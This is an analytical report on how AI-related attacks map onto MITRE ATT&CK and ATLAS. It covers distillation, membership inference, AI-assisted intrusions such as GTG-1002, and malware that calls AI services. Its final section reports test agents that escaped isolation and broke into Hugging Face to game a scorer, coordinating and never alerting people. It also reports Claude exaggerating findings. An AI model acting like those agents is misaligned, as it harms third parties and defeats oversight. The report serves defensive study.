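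Carlini and colleagues argue that model extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees how the cipher encrypts them, and tries to deduce the secret key. Someone extracting a model similarly tries to deduce its weights from its answers to inputs they choose. Carlini and colleagues' method also borrows from differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher encrypts slightly different messages.

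Stealing a model's weights resembles breaking a cipher, but the match isn't perfect. A cipher can count as broken before anyone has learned the key, for instance if its output can be distinguished from random data, whereas a model thief wants the weights. Models also work with rounded decimal numbers, which adds errors that someone attacking a cipher doesn't face.

The bigger difference is in the defence. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers whose output reveals nothing useful about the key. A model's output has to be informative because customers pay for the information. Its owner can round the scores or return only a label, but can't make the answers look random. Cryptanalysis is therefore a partial analogue of exact model extraction.

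Reverse engineering is another partial analogue. An engineer copying a rival's program can also feed it inputs and study the results, but usually learns more by taking apart the program file. Keeping that file on the company's own servers is a strong defence for ordinary software. It protects a model less well, because an attacker can use queries alone to recover the weights of a small model or train a rough imitation of a large one.

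### Distillation

Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a security matter when a competitor does it against the owner's wishes.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026). The companies reached Claude through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those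 of unrelated customers.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If the exchanges were spread evenly, each account had about 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily exceed that, so a per-account request limit would not have caught them.

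These claims come from a company with a commercial interest, but others have backed them. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

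China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports widespread claims that these companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Those claims affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not how the technique works.

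Distillation has a full analogue in web scraping, in which a competitor uses automated requests to copy a website's prices or articles. In both cases, the attacker wants valuable content without paying to produce it, and exploits a service that has to answer strangers to be useful. The defences are also similar. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want companies to share information, since one campaign may use several providers. Website owners know these methods, but they also know that a patient scraper gets around them.

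The agencies' remaining, more unusual recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that the copied model turns out worse. This amounts to data poisoning by the defender. It could harm honest customers whose behaviour looks suspicious, and the agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such measures.

None of this helps when the copier never contacts the service. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been buying records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

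### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records and lets outsiders use it. Someone who already has a man's medical details could enter them and check how confident the model's answer is. Models usually fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the man was a patient. The attacker doesn't need to extract any record, because the man's presence in the data is itself private.

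Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attacker correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside it whom he wrongly identifies. Here are two invented attacks, each on 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who weren't:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 600 | 10 |
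| Wrongly identified | 500 | 1 |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Share of all 2,000 people judged correctly | 55% | 50.5% |
| Share of accusations that are right | 55% | 91% |

Attack B is barely more accurate than a coin toss overall, but it is the more worrying attack for the ten people it exposes. The reliability of its flags also depends on what share of the candidates were patients in the data. If only one candidate in a hundred was, about nine in ten of the candidates B flagged would be false positives.

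Differential privacy puts a limit on all such attacks. The developer trains the model in a way that restricts the influence of any one record and adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely without that record. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much the probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Whatever method an attacker uses, it follows that

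true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ

where exp(ε) is 2.718 to the power of ε. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can't identify more than 0.27% of the people in the data, which rules out attack B. If ε is 3, he could identify up to 2%. At ε = 8 the formula rules out practically nothing. Small values give real protection, but they need more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

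Defenders are much better off here than with adversarial examples, because the limit also holds for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The idea came from research on ordinary databases. A company might refuse to reveal whether Anna is ill but agree to say how many people in a group are. If it reports seven ill people in her department, and six when the question leaves her out, anyone who sees both answers can work out that Anna is ill.

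In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding a small error to each answer often doesn't protect the data. They considered a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people and gives approximate counts for any group. If the errors are much smaller than √*n*, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the whole database. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so errors of two or three would not prevent this. Cynthia Dwork, Nissim and others introduced differential privacy three years later.

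Reconstruction is more ambitious than membership inference and closer to what MITRE calls Invert AI Model, in which the attacker rebuilds training data from a model's confidence scores. Membership inference has an exact analogue in genetics. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's published averages alone whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting access to such data.

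Membership inference has a full analogue in Homer's attack, which involved no AI. The two attacks have the same aim and exploit the same flaw, since averages and trained models both retain traces of the individuals whose data went into them. Differential privacy protects both averages and models but makes them less accurate.

### What ATT&CK was never meant to cover

Membership inference lacks an ATT&CK reference because MITRE built ATT&CK from reports of intruders on company networks. Homer carried out his attack without breaking into a network, using published figures that anyone could have used. A cryptographer who studies a cipher's output doesn't break in either, and the same is largely true of a spammer who pads his message with innocent words. Their work appeared in the literature on privacy, cryptography and spam filtering, which was of little use to an analyst looking for an intruder.

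A blank reference in ATLAS can therefore mean either that an attack is new or that researchers in another branch of security studied its older form. In the earlier count, the technique Exfiltration via AI Inference API, which includes membership inference and model extraction, has no match even in the version that puts the overlap at 50%. Yet one of the attacks it covers has a full analogue, and another has been a recognisable problem in cryptanalysis for decades. Any comparison of MITRE's two catalogues will overstate how much of AI security is new to security research.

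When an attack has no conventional analogue, a company's security staff may lack the skills to defend against it. A team that knows ATT&CK well may have no one who can choose a value of ε, the privacy parameter in differential privacy, and its alarms may not go off during an attack that consists entirely of permitted queries. Statisticians and cryptographers can help with these problems. No older profession has a solution for altered photos that a model misreads but a person doesn't.

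## Attackers who use AI: what is new in their behaviour

When attackers use AI against an ordinary company network, the victim may not own a model at all, so anything new has to be in how the attackers use theirs. Some of the most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared ATT&CK with the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

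Guru and colleagues classified everything they recorded under ATT&CK. But they concluded that ATT&CK doesn't capture what makes the most dangerous attackers dangerous, which they think is how those attackers use an AI agent to combine techniques.

### What the accounts used Claude for

For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, identified the techniques in it, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across all 14 of that version's tactics. The observations cover 482 different entries, more than half of the catalogue. Guru and colleagues call these entries "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another, but the number evidently includes both.

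| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware (T1587) | 69% |
| Disguising files or code (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Process injection (T1055) | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (a whole tactic) | 6.5% |

Attackers mostly wanted help with preparation, such as writing and disguising malware, which they can do on their own machines before they touch a victim. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside the victim's network. Attacks on cloud services and on Active Directory, the system that manages users and computers on most Windows networks, were also less common than in real intrusions.

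The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which may be more or fewer than the number carried out against a victim. Somebody may ask for a password-stealing script and never run it, and an attacker may do half of a break-in without asking Claude anything.

The pattern changed only slightly over the year. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a network) rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median was 16 in both halves of the year.

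### Why every observation fitted

The way Anthropic selected the accounts makes a complete match with ATT&CK much weaker evidence that attackers who use AI do nothing new. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because it knew enough about them to map their techniques. An account whose activity fit ATT&CK poorly would have been less likely to be included.

Anthropic then looked for ATT&CK techniques in each summary. This method had no category for actions that match no technique, so every action would seem to fit one. A stricter test would use a random sample of accounts and have two analysts classify the actions separately, letting them mark any that match no technique.

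The mapping seems to record what attackers asked Claude to help with, but not their use of AI itself. Version 18 already had a sub-technique for obtaining access to AI tools (T1588.007), which in principle applies to all 832 attackers, since they were using Claude. If it had been counted for all of them, its technique family would be at 100%, but the most common family in the results is capability development, at 69%. With this method, the use of AI was very unlikely to show up as a new behaviour.

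Anthropic could also study only its own users, and only those it caught, so the data leave out attackers who run open models on their own computers or who hid their purpose well. The low figure for lateral movement might mean that attackers rarely want AI for it, or that they use something other than Claude.

The complete match is still some evidence that attackers are not using new techniques at the level of single actions. If they had been asking Claude for an entirely unfamiliar kind of action, someone reading through the activity of 832 accounts would probably have noticed.

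### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), by adding up three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** the attacker's intent and skill, his efforts to avoid detection, and any intelligence about who he is. Claude itself grades the skill from his prompts and his use of tools.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how much the model could help with the harm, and which product the attacker used. Programming interfaces and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, get the most points because they can automate actions.
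- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or possible consequences.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. An attacker who builds working malware with Claude might score 25 for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but 0 for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 55. Addition suits Anthropic because it wants to notice the attacker before he has a victim. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

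Most of the usual signs of a serious attacker were only weakly correlated with the score. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so an unskilled person with a capable model can now use nearly as many techniques as an expert.

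Lateral movement was the best sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap comes from how Anthropic built the score, because someone moving through a network already has a victim and tends to get points for impact. Some of the finer comparisons also depend on very few accounts. For example, remote logins were several times more common among the highest-risk accounts, but fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for them.

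The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, though they concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. Since the mix of techniques hardly changed, the rise must come largely from the other things the score measures. Perhaps attackers used the same techniques to do more damage, or perhaps Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting intent and consequences, but we can't tell these explanations apart from the published figures.

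### Verizon and the other AI companies

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of security incidents, includes some of the same results. Anthropic supplied 11 months of data for it and added a twelfth month for its own study, so any agreement between the two reports about these accounts comes largely from counting the same people twice.

Reports by other AI companies are a better check, because they concern different users. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five government-linked groups had used language models, mainly for research, translation and help with scripts. The companies said they had seen no particularly novel techniques. Google reached a similar conclusion about attackers' use of Gemini in January 2025, finding that it let them work faster and in greater volume. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to their old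 methods to save time.

These companies have a commercial reason to play down what their products can do for criminals. That motive less easily explains why Anthropic also found only familiar techniques, since it draws a more alarming conclusion from its data. However, all three assessments came out before November 2025, when Anthropic described a campaign in which an agent did most of the work.

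### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group ran Claude Code, an AI agent, on a computer with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It connected the agent to freely available testing tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving tools to a model. The agent could then run the tools and read the results itself, instead of suggesting commands for a person to type.

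Guru and colleagues describe what it did in one of the victims' networks. They name the last two techniques in this table, and the others are the closest matches in ATT&CK:

| What the agent did | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|
| Scanned and mapped services on the internet | Active Scanning (T1595) |
| Used a flaw in a public web server to reach the internal cloud network | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
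| Gathered private keys and access tokens | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
| Logged in to other machines | Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) |
| Compressed tens of thousands of internal records | Archive Collected Data (T1560) |

A security analyst would have recognised every row ten years ago. The web server had a server-side request forgery flaw, the type of weakness that EchoLeak's last step resembled. Altogether, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, but GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100.

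People still chose the overall direction, and a person directed the final download of the stolen records. In its first report on the campaign, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that the group targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

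Guru and colleagues attribute the score to orchestration, which means deciding which techniques to use, in what order, and when to change course. They argue that since GTG-1002's techniques were ordinary, the difference must lie in how the agent linked them.

The score can't support that argument. It rises with clear intent, intelligence about the attacker, the use of agentic tools and real consequences, so a state-sponsored group that broke into government systems with Claude Code would score very highly regardless of how it chose its next step. The description of the campaign is better evidence because it shows an agent choosing targets inside a network and adapting to systems that nobody had prepared it for.

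### Is orchestration a technique?

In June 2026, MITRE's ATT&CK had no IDs for orchestration, real-time decisions to change course, or attacks that run without human intervention. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add them.

The obvious objection is that ATT&CK numbers techniques, while orchestration is the choice among them. Every competent intruder has always had to make that choice, and making it well isn't a new technique. Orchestration also exploits no flaw of its own, so two of the three questions in the test for an analogue (whether the flaw is of the same kind and whether the defence is the same) don't apply.

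MITRE can also record this information elsewhere. It documents whole campaigns, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a format called Attack Flow for recording the order in which an attacker used techniques. According to Glexia, a security company, ATT&CK now lists a campaign called "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign" (C0062), which is evidently GTG-1002. In that entry, orchestration describes the whole campaign, which is where it belongs according to the objection.

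Software that picks its next target by itself could arguably have its own ATT&CK entry, since ATT&CK already has entries for automation, including Automated Collection (T1119) and Automated Exfiltration (T1020). MITRE's editorial criteria also include whether defenders need a different way to detect a behaviour. Defenders might need one if an agent moves from scanning to stolen keys to a second server faster than any person could.

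Guru and colleagues partly accept the objection. Their proposed remedy is to add new "cross-cutting categories" that would mark autonomous behaviour across several techniques, rather than to list one more technique. El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, answers that ATLAS already exists and is the catalogue that should change.

The label would be hard to apply, whichever catalogue includes it. The victim's logs record that somebody scanned a server and logged in with a stolen key, but not whether the decisions came from a person or a model. Anthropic knew because it ran the model. An incident team without help from the AI company would have to guess from the speed and variety of the commands. This doesn't rule the label out, because MITRE already includes some behaviour that victims can't see, such as an attacker's research before a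 break-in.

Automated orchestration also has precedents. In 1988 the Morris worm spread between computers without human direction, trying a flaw in one program, then a weakness in another, then a list of likely passwords. In the 2010s MITRE built CALDERA, a system for testing defences that picks its next ATT&CK technique based on what it has found on the network so far. But the worm followed a fixed list of methods, and CALDERA's planner could use only actions whose requirements and effects its developers had described in advance. GTG-1002's agent dealt with a software-signing system it hadn't been told to expect, which an attacker would have needed a skilled person to do before language models.

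Orchestration by an agent is best understood as an existing technique carried out by a new kind of attacker, and the steps it connects have full analogues. A company could have stopped GTG-1002's agent the same way it could have stopped a human intruder, by repairing the flaw in the web server or limiting what each key could open. Orchestration does weaken defences that rely on people responding in time. A team that needs half a day to investigate an alert may cope with an intruder who works office hours but lose to an agent that doesn't pause, so for that team the analogue is only partial.

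Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, concludes that defenders should use behaviour as well as traditional indicators to detect AI attacks. For instance, an alarm could go off when one account scans the network, reads several private keys and logs in to five servers within minutes. A defender can write that rule with existing technique numbers.

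### Breaches in Mexico

A later case supports the view that speed is the main change. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and found that the attacker had used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the intrusion, according to *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos examined the part involving a municipal water and drainage utility, where the attacker used AI to identify and target the systems that control physical equipment.

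VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that, according to Dragos, the techniques in the attack came largely from publicly available methods. The attack might look new because attackers used to need knowledge of industrial systems, which is scarce. Claude kept improving the attacker's tools in response to his feedback, which cut the time to build them from days or weeks to hours.

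Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes activity that may be related, against a transport organisation, ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers relied on "living off the land", which means using programs already installed on the victim's computers and leaves little malware to find. They wrote and rewrote short scripts to copy the data they wanted, and ran their own copies of NextChat, a chat interface for language models, on the machines they attacked from. Living off the land is an old method, and ATT&CK covers the individual programs involved.

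### LAMEHUG and SesameOp

In most of these cases, the AI helps the attacker on his side. Some malware contacts an AI service from the victim's computer.

Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported the LAMEHUG malware in July 2025 and linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Officials received an email with an attachment disguised as a document. When someone opened it, the malware sent written requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available language model. One was for commands to gather details of the computer and its network and save them in a text file, and another was for commands to copy documents from the user's folders. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attacker.

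Ordinary malware contains its commands or fetches them from the attacker's server, while LAMEHUG gets them from a model through Hugging Face. A scanner that searches a file for known malicious commands will miss LAMEHUG because the commands aren't in the file. It would miss malware that fetches commands from a server for the same reason, so defenders have had to deal with this problem for decades. They watch what a program does when it runs, and LAMEHUG's commands still have to read the folders and send the files somewhere. Defenders can also search for LAMEHUG's prompts and Hugging Face access key, which are fixed parts of the malware.

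LAMEHUG therefore has a full analogue in malware that downloads its commands. The aim is the same, the weakness is still a person who opens an attachment, and the same defences work. The published requests were fixed, but a future version might inspect each computer and request commands suited to it, which would make its behaviour less predictable.

ATLAS does list this behaviour, as Generate Malicious Commands. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* notes that attackers may generate such commands through resellers like those in the distillation campaigns, which can make the requests harder for the AI company to spot.

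SesameOp is a backdoor that uses an AI service only to relay commands and results. Microsoft found it in July 2025 while investigating a break-in where the attackers had been inside the network for months. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, in a part of the service where developers store messages for their assistants. The backdoor collected the commands, ran them and put the results in the same account. No model wrote or interpreted the commands or results, so a shared online document would have worked almost as well.

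Zenity contributed a case study of SesameOp to ATLAS, and the malware also inspired the AI Service API technique there. The match with Web Service suggested earlier is a full analogue. In both, the attacker tries to pass messages unnoticed by relying on the company's trust in traffic to a well-known site. The defences are also the same. A company can restrict which programs may contact the service, and the service's owner can close the attacker's account, as OpenAI did. Blocking the whole service would also work, but only for companies whose staff don't need it.

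### AI in ATT&CK's own entries

ATT&CK has had an entry on attackers' use of AI since early 2024, and MITRE has added more in its two major releases since version 18:

| Entry | Release | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | April 2024 | Getting access to AI tools |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | April 2026 | Using AI services to research targets |
| Generate Content (T1683) | April 2026 | Producing text, sound, images or video for an attack |
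| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | October 2026 | Giving a model malicious instructions directly |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | October 2026 | Planting instructions where a model will read them |

MITRE created the first ATT&CK entry on attackers' use of AI on 11 March 2024, according to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the entry. Its example is Contagious Interview, a group that lures job seekers with fake interviews and appears to have used AI to make images and other content. MITRE lists the entry under Obtain Capabilities, alongside malware, exploits and stolen certificates, and describes attackers who use a language model as outsourcing or automating some of their tasks. This treats AI as another tool attackers can acquire, so the older entries for acquiring tools are full analogues. Preventive controls work poorly against all of them because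 attackers acquire the tools where victims can't see it happen.

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) reports that APT42, an Iranian group, used language models to look for official email addresses and research possible business partners. It also reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used them to identify think tanks and experts as phishing targets. MITRE compares this with searching websites directly. The information was already public, and publishing less of it helps against both methods, so this behaviour has a full conventional analogue as well. The attacker benefits because the model collects and summarises the material for him.

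MITRE's *Generate Content* entry isn't specific to AI. It covers material that attackers write themselves, pay someone else to write, or generate with AI. Examples include fake job adverts, forged official letters and altered voices in live calls. Most companies can still use the old defence of calling back on a number they already have, but those that identify callers by the sound of their voice can no longer rely on that check.

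SCYTHE, which sells software for testing defences, takes the two additions in April as a sign that attackers are already using these methods. But the methods were not new in 2026, because T1588.007 had mentioned reconnaissance and writing phishing messages two years earlier. MITRE has since split that activity into finer categories.

The April release would also change the results if Anthropic repeated its study. Defense Evasion was the most common tactic in its data, appearing in the activity of 84.4% of accounts, so after the split the same accounts could be spread over 15 tactics.

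According to MITRE's *Version History*, smaller releases normally correct errors and don't add content, so the next substantial change came in October. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the new version, lists the two prompt injection entries in the Execution column, alongside ways of getting a computer to run commands, such as PowerShell. Unlike the earlier additions, these two concern attacks on AI systems, which MITRE had previously left mainly to ATLAS. If a company's email assistant follows an attacker's instructions, an analyst can now record that step in ATT&CK, together with what the attacker did with the data.

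## AI agents that break into systems without a human attacker

ATT&CK and ATLAS both assume that somebody meant to attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. An analyst can describe most of what the agents did in conventional cybersecurity terms, but identifying the attacker is harder.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

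OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw and submit a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

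Some of them reached the internet anyway. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, between 11 and 13 July they:

- ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers
- took full control of at least one server
- obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and some internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The damage to customers seems to have been small. The security company Elastic reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to security challenges, in five datasets.

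OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

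These figures are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says the model made mistakes, and METR can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report has a note wherever a removal hid something important to its conclusions.

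### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, agents had worked out the flags another way. The reasoning they wrote out before acting shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

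OpenAI's report puts more weight on cheating by finding solutions online. METR's data are consistent with both that motive and an interest in the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model assigned these motives too, and METR didn't have time to check them closely.

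The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. During training, the research model had sometimes received a reward after probing systems outside its task, and this probing became more common over at least one training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent's aim here means whatever its actions and written reasoning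 point towards, whether or not the model really wants anything.

Organisations other than OpenAI have reported similar incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during security tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, covering 122 runs. All of these agents were being tested, so the cases are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

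### Were the individual actions conventional?

OpenAI describes the intrusion without using ATT&CK numbers, and METR concentrates on the agents' reasoning and cooperation. Elastic did assign numbers, working from the public accounts:

| ATT&CK technique | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Using a flaw in software that outsiders can reach |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Running commands on the victim's machine |
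| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Finding passwords or keys that somebody left readable |
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Logging in with genuine credentials |
| Remote Services (T1021) | Logging in to further machines |
| Application Layer Protocol (T1071) | Hiding commands in ordinary network traffic |
| Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) | Finding out what is running in a cloud system |

Three of these techniques (T1190, T1552 and T1021) also fit what GTG-1002's agent did under human direction. Elastic adds a few ATLAS entries, such as AI Supply Chain Compromise, but these also have ATT&CK counterparts.

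Elastic had a reason to look for familiar behaviour, because it sells detection software and wanted to show which of its existing rules would apply. Its list also omits the agents' cooperation, which takes up much of METR's report. But human attackers cooperate too, and ATT&CK doesn't list their conversations as a technique.

OpenAI says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", even though calling the attack unprecedented would have made its own failure easier to excuse. It adds that limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws, which took considerable skill, but a new flaw isn't a new technique. The first claim therefore holds. The steps that Elastic lists have full analogues because they are themselves conventional techniques.

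### Who was the adversary?

Elastic also describes the incident with the Diamond Model, a standard form with four fields: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It lists OpenAI's models as the adversary, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI as victims because the agents broke into both companies' systems. Both entries are defensible, but the form has no field for a company that built and started the adversary without intending an attack.

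ATT&CK's tactics fit better because an agent that collects passwords is performing Credential Access, whatever its purpose. An analyst goes wrong only by inferring a larger purpose from the tactics, such as spying or extortion. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to rebuild systems and replace credentials.

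OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. That may well be true, but people have dealt with unintended and unauthorised harm for a long time. Four older kinds of case resemble this one in different ways:

| Case | Intent | Authority | Who is responsible | What helps to predict the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | To spread, but not to do damage | None | The author | The program's code |
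| Malicious insider | Gain or revenge | Real access, misused | Mainly the insider | The insider's motive |
| Negligent insider | To get work done | Real access, used carelessly | Insider and employer | Habit and convenience |
| Industrial accident | None | Not relevant | Mainly the operator | Physics and engineering |
| Hugging Face intrusion | To pass a test | None at Hugging Face | Mainly OpenAI | The agents' written reasoning, in part |

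### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm in November 1988. He meant it to spread quietly and leave each computer usable. Administrators could have kept it out by faking an "already infected" signal, so he made the worm ignore that signal one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of computers slowed drastically.

The Morris worm is a good precedent for software that does more harm than its maker wanted, but a weaker one for responsibility, because Morris intended the unauthorised access and OpenAI didn't. In Morris's appeal, the court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without permission, but not that he intended the damage.

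The worm was also easier to predict, because experts could read its fixed list of methods in its code, whereas nobody can read an agent's next move from its weights. An agent's written reasoning helps with prediction, but Hugging Face couldn't see it, and it could rest on false beliefs. For example, some agents thought that part of ExploitGym's scorer might run on Hugging Face's servers. A defender who knew how the test worked would have seen no reason for them to look there.

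### Insiders

A malicious insider uses access granted by an employer against that employer. Part of what happened inside OpenAI fits this description, because the company had given the agents working accounts on a shared service. The usual precautions against insiders, such as narrow permissions and alarms for unusual activity, also apply to agents. Strom and colleagues defined ATT&CK's subject as external adversaries, but MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since stretched that definition by using the catalogue to record what insiders do.

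To Hugging Face, however, the agents were outsiders with no authority. They also had no grudge and nothing to sell. An insider who steals from his employer mostly worries about being caught by a person, whereas METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks and only rarely about hiding from people. No outsider had tricked the agents, so they were not confused deputies either, unless the messages they sent each other count as tricks.

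The agents' motive is close to that of a negligent insider. An employee who sends customer files to her private email so that she can finish a report at the weekend is trying to do her job. An employer who sets impossible deadlines shares the blame, much as OpenAI does for setting impossible tasks. But negligence means failing to think about a risk, and many of the agents noted that the attack was out of scope before they joined it.

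A better match is the employee who knowingly breaks rules to meet a target. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Like the agents, those employees satisfied a measure instead of doing the work behind it, and saw colleagues doing the same. But the agents and the employees differ in what restrains them. Bank staff can lose their jobs or go to prison, and some of them complained to their managers. None of the agents in METR's transcripts reported the attack to anyone at OpenAI.

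### Industrial accidents

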